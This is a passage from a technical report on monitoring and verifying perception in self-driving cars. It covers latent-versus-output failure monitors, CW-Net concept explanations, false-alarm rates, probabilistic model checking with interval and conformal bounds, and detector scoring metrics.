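For LaneSegNet, a frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the real ones. This was measured by the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other, in both directions. For VAD, the main definition of failure was a planned path that differed from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average over the next three seconds.

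They compared three kinds of monitor. The first read only latents, the second read only information available outside the network, and the third read both. For LaneSegNet, the outside information was 167 numbers calculated from the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length, curvature, smoothness and constancy of width. For VAD, it was 24 numbers describing the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command (such as "turn left").

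The scores are AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen frame without a failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Failure | Latents | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes more than 0.5 m off | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
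| VAD: path more than 2 m off on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: more than 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD: less than 1 m from a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

The latent monitors predict failures, but the outside information alone (second column) was at least about as good in every row, and adding latents to it never produced a clear gain. For LaneSegNet, the combined monitor scored 0.0135 lower than the outside information alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.035 to +0.008. Repeating the training with five random seeds gave an average gain of 0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to +0.027, so a small benefit is still possible.

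Advani and colleagues also tried training the two monitors separately and combining their scores. If the car discarded the 20 percent of frames with the highest risk scores, the failure rate among the rest was 32.86 percent with the output monitor alone and 32.78 percent with the combined scores.

Whether access to internal states appears to help depends on the baseline. Under a slightly wider definition of failure that included collisions, VAD's latents scored 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the car's motion and the command, and 0.815 for the planned path and the command. Anyone who tested only those two baselines would have concluded that internal access helps, but the motion, planned path and command together scored 0.900.

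The comparison may be circular for VAD, because the program that labels the failures measures them from the planned path, which the outside monitor also reads. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two rows of the table, whose labels depend on the positions of road boundaries and other road users, which this monitor doesn't receive. The outside monitor still did better for road boundaries. A separate comparison for other road users found practically no difference between the two monitors, and neither performed well.

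Novelty was a weak signal by comparison. The best density model for LaneSegNet scored 0.729. For VAD, with collisions included, the density models scored 0.500 on camera features and 0.526 on BEV features, about as good as guessing.

### What would overturn the result

The audit covers two networks and uses fairly small probes, and nobody has yet replicated it. A larger probe might detect information that these missed, especially since Advani and colleagues compressed the latents heavily. They averaged VAD's BEV features over the whole grid before fitting the density model. In a 100-by-100 grid, a pedestrian who occupies one cell contributes a ten-thousandth of that average.

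The datasets may also favour outside information, such as the car's own motion. Earlier work on nuScenes found that a simple network could plan competitively from that motion alone. The latents might be more useful for prediction, and the car's motion less so, on recordings with more varied driving or in fog that is rare in the training data.

The most important untested failure is a missed pedestrian. The LaneSegNet label compares only lanes that the software managed to match, so it doesn't count a missing lane as an error, and the audit excludes frames without any match. Badly drawn lanes tend to be wavy or uneven, so a program can recognise them from the output, much as plausibility checks do with tracks. A missed pedestrian leaves no such irregularity in the list of objects. If the latent representation retains a weak trace of the pedestrian, a probe might find it where an output monitor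 can't. Showing this would require repeating the comparison with missed objects as the failure, and finding that adding latents to a strong output monitor clearly raises the score on new recordings.

### Turning and driving straight

In the table's fourth row, all three monitors score above 0.9 at predicting when VAD's heading is more than 10 degrees off. These scores can be misleading because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well by recognising turns. The driving command alone scored 0.795.

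In a hypothetical test of 1,000 frames, 800 are on straight roads and 16 of those are failures. The other 200 are in turns, and 80 of those are failures. A monitor gives every frame in a turn a risk score of 1 and every frame on a straight road a score of 0. It can't distinguish failures from other frames within turns, yet its AUROC is about 0.85, because 83 percent of the failures are in turns and only 13 percent of the other frames are.

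When Advani and colleagues looked only at strongly curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance. For sideways errors, the best AUROC on these paths fell to about 0.70. A car using one of these monitors would get warnings in most turns but little help in deciding which turn is going wrong. An engineer can detect this problem by calculating AUROC separately for turns and straight roads, and likewise for day and night or city and motorway.

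### CW-Net and the planner's concepts

A probe produces a risk score but doesn't show an engineer what has gone wrong. Concept models instead translate internal states into named situations. One of them is CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), which researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) had already described the method.

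A planner trained on 80 hours of human driving receives the environment model and a map, and proposes a set of candidate paths. For each path $i$, it computes a latent representation $z_i$ of the path in its surroundings. A final layer turns $z_i$ into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new ones. The first, $C$, turns $z_i$ into values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second, $R'$, calculates the score from those values alone:

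$$r'_i=R'\big(C(z_i)\big)$$

Kenny and colleagues trained the two layers together and left the rest of the planner unchanged. $C$ learned the concepts from labelled driving situations, and $R'$ learned path preferences from the original planner's choices. In simulations on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, the new version's driving scores differed from the original's by less than 1 percent.

The score depends only on the concept values, so the displayed concepts directly affect the decision. The link is weaker in Alpamayo, where the path can depend on image data that the written explanation omits. The concept values may still not mean only what their labels suggest, because $R'$ receives exact numbers and training could make small differences in "close to cyclist" represent something else, such as the width of the road. The concepts also can't explain why the planner never proposed a better path.

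The concept layer makes many mistakes. In the 2024 version, it detected on average 77 percent of the situations to which a concept applied, but only 23 percent of its detections were correct. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the supplementary results of the *Nature* paper also show errors in classifying concepts.

### Three surprises on a test track

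The researchers put CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver and a screen that showed the concepts as percentages. They tested it on closed courses and private land. They describe three situations in which the driver misunderstood what the car was doing.

In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver blamed the pick-up area, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the value fell and the car set off. This test used a variant of the usual design.

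In the second, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, but the car stopped in the same place, with a similar rise in the value. The planner had treated the scene like training examples with a stopped vehicle ahead.

The third case involved a cyclist. The car always stopped safely, which gave the driver good reason to trust it, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent. The driver noticed this and began switching on the automation at lower speeds. The team later found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit them. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car each time. Tomov (2026) explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that this was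 an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps.

To test whether the display helps other people, Kenny and colleagues showed versions of these events to 120 online participants, giving one group the concept explanations and the other generic ones. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken belief. Average agreement was much lower with the concept explanations (3.37) than with the generic ones (5.46).

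The published paper also measures how well people predict the car's behaviour. According to The Rundown, one online study had nine Motional experts and 30 other participants, and another analysed responses from 99 people and compared concepts with a display of speed and steering. People made better predictions when they saw the concepts, including during surprising events in the larger study. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the online studies used real situations from Las Vegas roads. A person was driving the car when it recorded these situations, so the recordings are not evidence of how the planner behaves in traffic.

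The 120-person study used explanations that the track tests had already supported, so it was right to accept them. A driver on the road would also see wrong explanations, and would see them often with a precision of 23 percent. Nobody has shown that CW-Net prevents crashes.

### A faithful explanation of the wrong scene

CW-Net explains a planner's decision but does not check perception, because its input is the environment model. If the detector misses a pedestrian beside a van, the planner receives a scene with a van and an empty road, which a concept such as "close to another vehicle" can describe accurately. The display would then give the true reason for the car's choice even as the car drove towards the pedestrian.

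The cone and cyclist cases show how the two questions differ. At the cone, the screen correctly showed why the car stopped, but the stopped vehicle it displayed didn't exist. With the cyclist, perception was right but the planner didn't act on it. The driver couldn't have known from a low value for "close to cyclist" which part was at fault, because a missed detection, a planner without the right input and a poorly trained concept layer would all look the same on the screen.

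A simple program could narrow down where a fault lies by comparing the screen with the list of objects. If the list contains a cyclist 10 metres ahead and the concept stays below 1 percent, the fault lies somewhere after perception. If the cyclist is missing from both, the program detects no fault.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that detects most errors can be nearly useless as an alarm if errors are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains a critical miss. A monitor catches 93 percent of these frames and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. Out of a million frames, 100 contain a critical miss and the monitor catches 93. It also raises about 9,999 false alarms on the remaining 999,900. The share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is

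$$\frac{93}{93+9{,}999}\approx0.0092,$$

or under 1 percent. At ten frames a second, the car gets a false alarm about every 10 seconds. To make half the alarms correct, an engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009 percent, which is one false alarm every 18 minutes.

A 1 percent false-alarm rate is already optimistic. AUROC alone doesn't determine the rate, but we can calculate it by assuming that the risk scores of failures and of other frames follow normal distributions with the same spread. On that assumption, VAD's best monitor in the second row of the audit's table, with an AUROC of 0.924, would raise false alarms on about 29 percent of ordinary frames, or nearly three a second, if set to catch 93 percent of the failures. To catch the same share with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the monitor in the example would need an AUROC of about 0.996.

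Test results can overstate a monitor's precision. With collisions included, 31 percent of VAD's frames counted as failures, so even a mediocre monitor's alarms were right fairly often. Critical errors would be far rarer on the road, so the same monitor's precision would be lower there.

### Persistence and graded responses

The usual remedy for false alarms is to act only if an alarm persists for several frames. How much this helps depends on whether false alarms occur singly or in runs. The table uses the same false-alarm rate, 1 percent of frames, and a speed of 20 m/s. In the last column, false alarms occur in runs that last ten frames on average, and each run counts once.

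| Consecutive alarms required | Added delay | Distance | Interval between false alarms, independent frames | Interval, runs of ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 m | 10 s | 100 s |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2 m | 17 min | 111 s |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 4 m | 28 h | 123 s |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 8 m | 32 years | 152 s |

Requiring three alarms in a row almost completely solves the problem if false alarms are independent from frame to frame. Suppose critical misses also last ten frames each, so that a million frames contain ten misses, and the monitor catches them all. It then raises about one false alarm per million frames, and 91 percent of its alarms are correct. If false alarms come in runs, it raises about 810, and precision falls back to 1.2 percent. Runs are more realistic because a monitor's errors tend to persist, as a detector's do. Engineers should therefore count false alarms on continuous recordings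 rather than shuffled frames.

The rule also fails to detect some real errors. A miss that lasts two frames never triggers it. For a miss that lasts exactly three frames, the chance of three alarms is $0.93^3$, or about 80 percent, if the monitor's own errors are independent.

The car can recover part of the added delay by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. After a single alarm, it might only build up pressure in the brakes, which passengers don't notice. If building pressure normally takes 0.2 seconds of the half-second braking delay, doing it early makes up for the wait for a third alarm. Hard braking could require both a persistent alarm and support from another source, such as lidar points in the car's path or a fault that the diagnostic graph has traced to the camera.

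The car can also slow down gently. If it brakes from 20 to 15 m/s at 1 m/s², its stopping distance falls from 45 to 28 metres. If the alarm was false and the car speeds up again at the same rate, the passengers lose just over a second. This makes sense in fog or with a dirty lens, where the risk may last for minutes. It does little for the pedestrian beside the van, because the car travels almost 90 metres before it has slowed to 15 m/s.

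## Verifying perception together with the vehicle's behaviour

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian waiting at the kerb by a junction. If the car goes straight on, it passes two metres from her and nothing happens. If it turns right, its path may cross hers just as she steps off. The perception error is the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the detector would respond the same way to both. Whether the error is harmless or fatal depends on the planned path, the speed and what the detector reports in the next few frames. To account for these factors, an engineer has to verify perception, planning, control and vehicle motion together as a closed loop, in which each output affects the next input.

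### What a proof about the network alone establishes

Formal verification of a neural network usually leaves the vehicle out. The most common requirement is the one mentioned earlier, stability under small changes to one image. Let $x$ be an image in which the network gives a pedestrian a score $s(x)$ above the detection threshold $t$. The verifier tries to prove that

$$s(x')>t\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon,$$

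so that she stays detected if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

A tiny network shows why this is hard. The input $x$ varies between −1 and 1. Two ReLU units compute $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-x)$, the score is $1.5-h_1-h_2$, and the threshold is zero. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit calculates that both lie between 0 and 1, so the score could be as low as −0.5, and it can't prove the requirement. But the two units are never positive together, so the score never falls below 0.5. The verifier can prove this by treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases. However, the number of cases can double with every unit, the same growth that makes full test coverage impractical. Good verifiers avoid many of these splits, but not enough to handle large networks.

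Perception networks have millions of parameters or more, but network verification in general "only scales to DNNs of modest size", according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025). An experiment in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limit. Geng and colleagues included a controller network with two hidden layers of 16 units in the proof, but replaced the network that reads the camera image with a statistical bound on its error. The image network has only two convolutional layers, far fewer than a road-going detector, but its input has 240,000 pixels.

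Even a successful proof covers very little driving. If the pedestrian takes half a step, some pixels change from dark coat to bright pavement, which is a much larger change than any small $\varepsilon$ allows, so the next frame needs a new proof. And if the network missed her in the original image, a verifier may be able to prove that it also misses her in every image within $\varepsilon$ of it.

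### Replacing the network with a model of its errors

The alternative is to treat the network as a black box and measure its outputs. An engineer runs it on labelled data and records how often it detects an object in each true state, for example at each distance. The resulting table of probabilities replaces the camera and the network. Combining this table with the equations for the controller and the car gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.

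In a simplified example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 12 m/s, and its software decides once a second whether to brake. If the software detects the vehicle, the car brakes at 6 m/s² for the next second. Otherwise it holds its speed. From 12 m/s, the car covers 9 metres in a second if it brakes and 12 metres if it doesn't. From 6 m/s, it covers 3 metres if it brakes and 6 metres if it doesn't. The detection probability is 0.7 at 32 metres and 0.9 at all shorter distances.

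| Distance and speed | If detected | If missed | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m, 12 m/s | 23 m, 6 m/s | 20 m, 12 m/s | 3.3% |
| 20 m, 12 m/s | 11 m, 6 m/s | 8 m, 12 m/s: too close to stop | 10.9% |
| 23 m, 6 m/s | Stops | 17 m, 6 m/s | 0.01% |
| 17 m, 6 m/s | Stops | 11 m, 6 m/s | 0.1% |
| 11 m, 6 m/s | Stops | 5 m, 6 m/s | 1% |
| 5 m, 6 m/s | Stops | Collision | 10% |

The last column comes from working backwards from the outcomes. If $p$ is the detection probability in a state, then

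$$P(\text{collision})=p\,P(\text{collision after braking})+(1-p)\,P(\text{collision after holding speed}).$$

At 20 metres and 12 m/s, this is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times1=0.109$. At the start it is $0.7\times0.0001+0.3\times0.109\approx0.033$.

A miss at 23 metres and 6 m/s leaves a collision probability of 0.1 percent, while a miss at 20 metres and 12 m/s makes a collision certain. A test that counts misses by distance would treat these two errors as almost the same.

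Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM, do this calculation for models with far more states. If the model leaves something open, such as where in a 5-metre stretch the car is, the checker can assume the worst possibility at every step. The answer is exact for the model, but the model may be wrong. In this example, the 0.01 percent figure depends on the four misses in a row being independent, and it would be far too low if misses persisted from frame to frame.

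### Why the probabilities become intervals

The detection probabilities are estimates. Suppose the engineer has 100 independent labelled frames for each of the six states, with 70 detections in the first and 90 in each of the others. The Clopper–Pearson method, a cautious way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives 95 percent intervals of 0.60 to 0.79 for the first state and 0.82 to 0.95 for each of the others. The estimated collision probability of 3.3 percent rises to 8.1 percent with the lowest values in every state and falls to 1.1 percent with the highest.

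Each interval also has a 5 percent chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one of the six is wrong could be as high as 30 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all six, the engineer has to limit each interval's chance of missing to $5/6\approx0.83$ percent. This makes the intervals wider and raises the worst case to about 10 percent.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build such intervals into an interval Markov decision process, a Markov model in which each probability may take any value in a range. They also correct for changes in the detection rate within a group, or bin, of distances. The engineer has to use bins because distance is continuous, but a confidence interval covers only a bin's average.

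For their correction, they fit a smooth curve, a logistic regression, to the detection rate over all distances. They then widen each bin's confidence interval at both ends by the amount the curve rises or falls within that bin. In their synthetic test, the true detection probability fell smoothly with distance and was 50 percent at 35 metres. It fell from 62 to 38 percent between 30 and 40 metres, so a 10-metre bin adds 24 points at each end. A 2-metre bin around 35 metres adds only 5 points, but it contains a fifth as many frames, which makes the interval wider before the correction.

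### YOLO11 and emergency braking in CARLA

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on an emergency-braking system in the CARLA simulator, with a version of the YOLO11 network as the detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The controller calculates the time to collision and a warning index based on the braking distance, then chooses no braking, light braking or full braking. The car does not brake whenever the network fails to detect the Prius.

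To build the model, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 metres away, which produced 181,000 labelled frames. To measure how often the car actually crashes, they ran the complete system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 runs, which puts the probability of avoiding a crash between about 30 and 38 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The range calculated from their model contained this interval at every bin width they tried. An older method that uses single estimates instead of intervals never gave a range that contained the true probability. Confidence intervals without the extra widening worked only for small bins. The logistic curve's own confidence interval failed for small bins because the real detection rate doesn't follow such a curve exactly.

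"Conservative" means that the calculated range contains the true probability, so a range from 0 to 100 percent is always conservative. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges become quite wide when the bins are large. They prove that the result is conservative at a chosen confidence level, but only if the logistic curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. They report that this condition largely held in their tests and leave its theoretical analysis to future work. An engineer with a new detector can't confirm the condition without knowing the true detection rates.

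The number of frames also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The confidence intervals are calculated as if frames were independent, but each run contributed about 360 frames, roughly ten a second, so a 5-metre bin holds about 4,300 frames from 500 approaches. At a detection rate of 80 percent, the margin is about ±1.2 percentage points for 4,300 independent frames and ±3.5 for 500. If neighbouring frames nearly always agree, the wider margin is more accurate. The model also relies on the detection rate measured at 6 m/s still applying when the car approaches at 20 m/s and brakes.

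### Separate models for light and dark

A single error model for all conditions can be badly misleading. Watson and colleagues show this with TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre of a taxiway and which way it is pointing. It classified the heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. In the dark, with the aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet's output was correct 499 times and wrongly indicated that the aircraft was turned to one side 621 times.

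Watson and colleagues therefore divide a journey into scenarios, each a fixed number of steps in one condition, and build a separate error model for each. They then reduce each scenario to two sets of numbers: a vector $b$ with the probability of failure from each starting state, and a matrix $A$ with the probabilities of finishing in each of the other states. For two scenarios in a row, the failure probabilities are

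$$b_1+A_1b_2.$$

In a small example of theirs, a system that starts a scenario in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, stays in state 1 with probability 0.6 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2 it fails with probability 0.1. Over two such scenarios, a system that starts in state 1 fails with probability $0.2+0.6\times0.2+0.2\times0.1=0.34$. Preparing these summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds on a laptop. The analyst can then combine them in any order with almost no further computation.

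For the aircraft, failure meant straying more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. Each scenario lasted 20 steps, and the aircraft had at least a 90 percent probability of starting on the centreline, pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
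| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The pooled model overestimates the danger tenfold in good light and greatly underestimates it in the dark. A car developer who pools recordings from clear and foggy weather should expect the same kind of error.

If nobody knows the order of conditions in advance, the analyst can look for a set of starting conditions from which every scenario fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and to which the system returns whenever it doesn't fail. After $k$ scenarios, the total probability of failure is then at most

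$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

Watson and colleagues prove this for bright taxiways with $\varepsilon=0.01$, which gives a bound of 9.6 percent after 10 scenarios and 63 percent after 100. For any mixture of bright and dark taxiways, $\varepsilon$ is 0.306, and the bound exceeds 80 percent after five scenarios.

The bound can be much too high. A second study models a small racing car that uses simulated lidar on a track of straights and turns. Four right turns in a row gave a failure probability of at most 6.9 percent from a good start, but the general rule for any mixture of right turns and straights allows up to 43 percent. A developer could still use the detailed analysis to see that left turns need work, because four of them gave 33.8 percent.

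This guarantee is weaker than the one for Cleaveland and colleagues' intervals. The proof is exact for the Markov model, but the model treats the measured error rates as the true ones. It also describes the aircraft with only five bands of sideways position and three of heading, and assumes that the error rates are constant within each combination of bands. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt". The comparison between bright and dark is more trustworthy than any single figure.

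### Conformal bounds on the size of an error

Some errors are a matter of size, such as how far from her true position the detector places a pedestrian. Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into a bound on the next one without assuming that they follow a normal distribution or any other particular form. The engineer collects $N$ errors for calibration, chooses an acceptable risk $\alpha$, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

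$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 errors and a risk of 1 percent, the position is $1{,}000\times0.99=990$. If the 990th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the next error will be at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 99 percent.

The 999 calibration errors and the new error make 1,000 values, and the new error is equally likely to have any rank among them. It can exceed the 990th smallest calibration error only if it is one of the ten largest values, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000. With fewer than 99 calibration errors, the method gives no finite bound at a risk of 1 percent.

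The detector gives no position for a missed pedestrian, so the engineer has to decide how to count the miss. Leaving it out makes the bound apply only to detected pedestrians. Counting it as an infinite error is more honest. If the detector missed nine of the 999, the 990th smallest error is still finite. With ten misses the bound becomes infinite, which correctly shows that the method can't bound the error at this level of risk.

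The argument about ranks requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Errors on frames from a drive generally aren't exchangeable. At ten frames a second, 999 successive frames cover about 100 seconds on perhaps one street, with the same few pedestrians in most of them. The error on a frame from another street on another evening isn't equally likely to take every rank among the errors on those frames.

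The argument also fails when conditions change. If the engineer calibrated in clear weather and fog then doubles every error, the bound is still 1.2 metres, but far more than 1 percent of errors exceed it, and nothing in the calculation shows this. Even when exchangeability holds, the 99 percent is only an average, like the calibration of confidence scores. If 1 percent of the frames show unlit roads, the bound can fail in every one of them and still hold in 99 percent of frames overall.

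### Whole journeys as the unit of calibration

Safety requires the bound to hold throughout an approach, not just in one random frame. The car from the start of this report travels at 20 m/s and starts braking about 45 metres from the obstacle, which includes a 2-metre reserve. If its distance error stays within 1.2 metres during the whole approach, it stops between 0.8 and 3.2 metres short of the obstacle. If the error may exceed 2 metres, nobody can prove that the car stops in time.

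One way to cover a whole journey is to calculate a separate bound for each time step and divide the total risk among the steps. With 90 steps and a total risk of 5 percent, each step gets about 0.056 percent, and a finite bound requires at least 1,799 recorded journeys. Such bounds also tend to be very loose.

Geng and colleagues use only the largest error from each journey, so they don't have to divide the risk across time. Frames within a journey may depend on one another in any way, as long as the journeys are independent. Because perception is worse in some places than in others, they also divide the state space into regions. For each region, they apply the conformal rule to each journey's largest error there. The risks for the regions add up to the total. Geng and colleagues use an optimisation program to set the region boundaries so that the bounds are tightest where this matters most.

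They then use reachability analysis, which calculates every state the vehicle could be in at each step if its perception errors stay within the bounds. If none of these states is a collision, the vehicle is safe with at least the chosen probability, here 95 percent.

The first test used Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 journeys of 90 steps, half for calibration and half for testing. With seven regions, the widths of the calculated position ranges added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best time-varying bounds. The bounds held in 95.2 percent of the test journeys.

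The second test modelled a one-tenth-scale racing car using lidar to take a corner. The analysis proved that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the time-based bounds. The total area of the calculated positions was almost the same for both. Calculating a five-second drive took 212 hours with nine regions and a separately chosen risk for each.

This guarantee is stronger than one for single frames because it covers the whole journey, but it holds only if the equations for the vehicle's motion are right and new journeys resemble the calibration journeys in their starting points, surroundings and controller. If a developer changes the planner, the car visits different places, and the errors measured during calibration are no longer a fair sample. The experiment by Geng and colleagues doesn't show what happens when conditions change after calibration, because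 the calibration journeys contained the same blur as the test journeys. They describe the blur as a realistic change of conditions, but it is a change only from the images on which the network was trained.

### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Statements such as "safe with 95 percent confidence" can hide two separate probabilities. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write them out. For training data $D$,

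$$\Pr_D\big[\Pr(\text{the journey is safe})\ge 1-\beta\big]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The inner probability concerns driving. In the braking example, $\beta$ is about 10 percent, so the upper limit on the collision probability is about one collision in ten approaches. The outer probability concerns the data. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, if many engineers each collected their own frames and repeated the calculation, at least 95 percent of them would get a true upper limit. Collecting more data can raise this confidence but won't make the car safer.

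Both probabilities refer to the environment where the engineer collected the data. To apply the result somewhere else, Peper and colleagues collect new labelled data there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. Suppose the old interval for detection at 20 metres is 0.82 to 0.95. In fog, the engineer records 88 detections in 100 independent frames. If every detection rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate in fog lies inside the interval is about 92 percent. With only 75 detections, it is about 3 percent, so the old safety result has almost no support in fog.

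This improves on assuming that the model still applies, but the result depends on how one combines the values for different states. Peper and colleagues recommend the median in practice, since a few states with little data can make the lowest value very small. But the median can be high even when the model is wrong for the last 20 metres before a collision. The lowest value, their more cautious option, can still overstate the chance that the model fits in every state. If each of six states has an independent 92 percent chance of fitting, the lowest value is 92 percent, but the chance that all six fit is $0.92^6$, or about 61 percent.

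The requirement itself also needs care. As an example, Peper and colleagues translate into logic the rule that the car must stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian in the road:

$$\text{always}\ \big(\text{pedestrian}\Rightarrow \text{speed}=0 \text{ within 5 s}\big).$$

In this rule, "pedestrian" has to refer to a person who is actually present. If it referred to the detector's output, a car that never detects anyone would satisfy the rule.

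### Reacting only to errors that endanger the vehicle

The same reasoning can help while the vehicle is driving. A system-level monitor checks whether a suspected perception error would make the planned path dangerous, instead of treating every suspected error alike. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes one such monitor, a network trained to assess whether the planner's proposed path is safe given a perception failure that the planner may have overlooked. If the path is unsafe, the network recommends a corrective one.

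The braking example shows the benefit of such a monitor. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the detector has just missed a stationary vehicle. If that vehicle would be 20 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 12 m/s, holding speed carries a 5 percent probability of collision. Braking for one second reduces this to 0.05 percent. If the vehicle would be 23 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 6 m/s, the probability is only 0.005 percent even without braking, so the car can wait for the next frame. A monitor that ignored speed would brake in both cases or in neither. If the planned path turns off before the suspected obstacle, the car need not react at all, which removes many of the false alarms that make detector monitors hard to use.

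Recovery also has to begin while the car can still avoid the collision. If the car is 8 metres from an obstacle and moving at 12 m/s, it needs 12 metres to stop, so even a perfect alarm comes too late unless there is room to swerve. Reachability analysis can identify such states in advance, but which states it identifies depends on how much perception error it allows for. Chakraborty and Bansal used reachability to find failures of camera-based controllers, but Geng and colleagues criticise them for choosing the error bound by hand. A bound chosen this way can reveal dangerous situations but can't guarantee that there are no others.

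A learned monitor offers no proof either, because its assessment of a path can be silently wrong, just as the detector's list of objects can. It also needs a sign of a possible error, such as lidar points without a matching object or a track that has vanished.

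## Testing before release

Before release, a developer can compare the detector's output with ground truth, which a monitor on the road doesn't have. The developer can also change the scene in a known way and compare the outputs before and after. Developers usually start with recordings, which are easy to rerun, and move on to complete simulated drives.

### Scoring a detector on labelled recordings

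A scoring program pairs detections with labels, usually by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A detection of the right class with an IoU above a set limit, often 0.5, counts as correct. Leftover detections count as ghost objects and leftover labels as missed objects. The program then calculates

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{ghosts}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{missed}}.$$

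Both depend on the score threshold. Suppose a recording contains five pedestrians, and the detector finds four of them and reports one ghost. Lowering the threshold step by step gives the following values.

| Score of the next detection | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Correct | 100% | 20% |
| 0.90 | Correct | 100% | 40% |
| 0.80 | Ghost | 67% | 40% |
| 0.70 | Correct | 75% | 60% |
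| 0.60 | Correct | 80% | 80% |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The common version uses, at each level of recall, the highest precision reached at that level or above. Here that precision is 100 percent up to 40 percent recall, 80 percent from 40 to 80 percent recall, and zero beyond, so AP is $0.4\times1+0.4\times0.8=0.72$. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. If the other two classes, cars and cyclists, score 0.90 and 0.84, mAP is $(0.72+0.90+0.84)/3=0.82$.

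The fifth pedestrian lowers AP by the same amount whether she is 8 metres ahead of the car or 80 metres away on the far pavement. AP also covers confidence thresholds that the car never uses. With the threshold at 0.75, this detector would miss three of the five pedestrians, but its AP would still be 0.72.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

The simplest remedy is to report recall separately for each range of distances, at the threshold the car will use. Other metrics estimate what an error would do to the driving. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake for an object that the detector missed. For a stationary object at distance $R$, a speed $v$ and a reaction time $t$, the answer is

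$$a=\frac{v^2}{2(R-vt)}.$$

A missed object can be scored by how hard the car would have to brake to stop before hitting it. At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, missing a stationary object 45 metres ahead scores 5.1 m/s², and missing one 30 metres ahead scores 8.3 m/s². The score for the whole miss is the highest value reached while the object goes undetected, capped at 10 m/s². The score for a ghost, a detected object that isn't there, is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by the time the ghost lasts. One ghost in the nuScenes dataset stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s.

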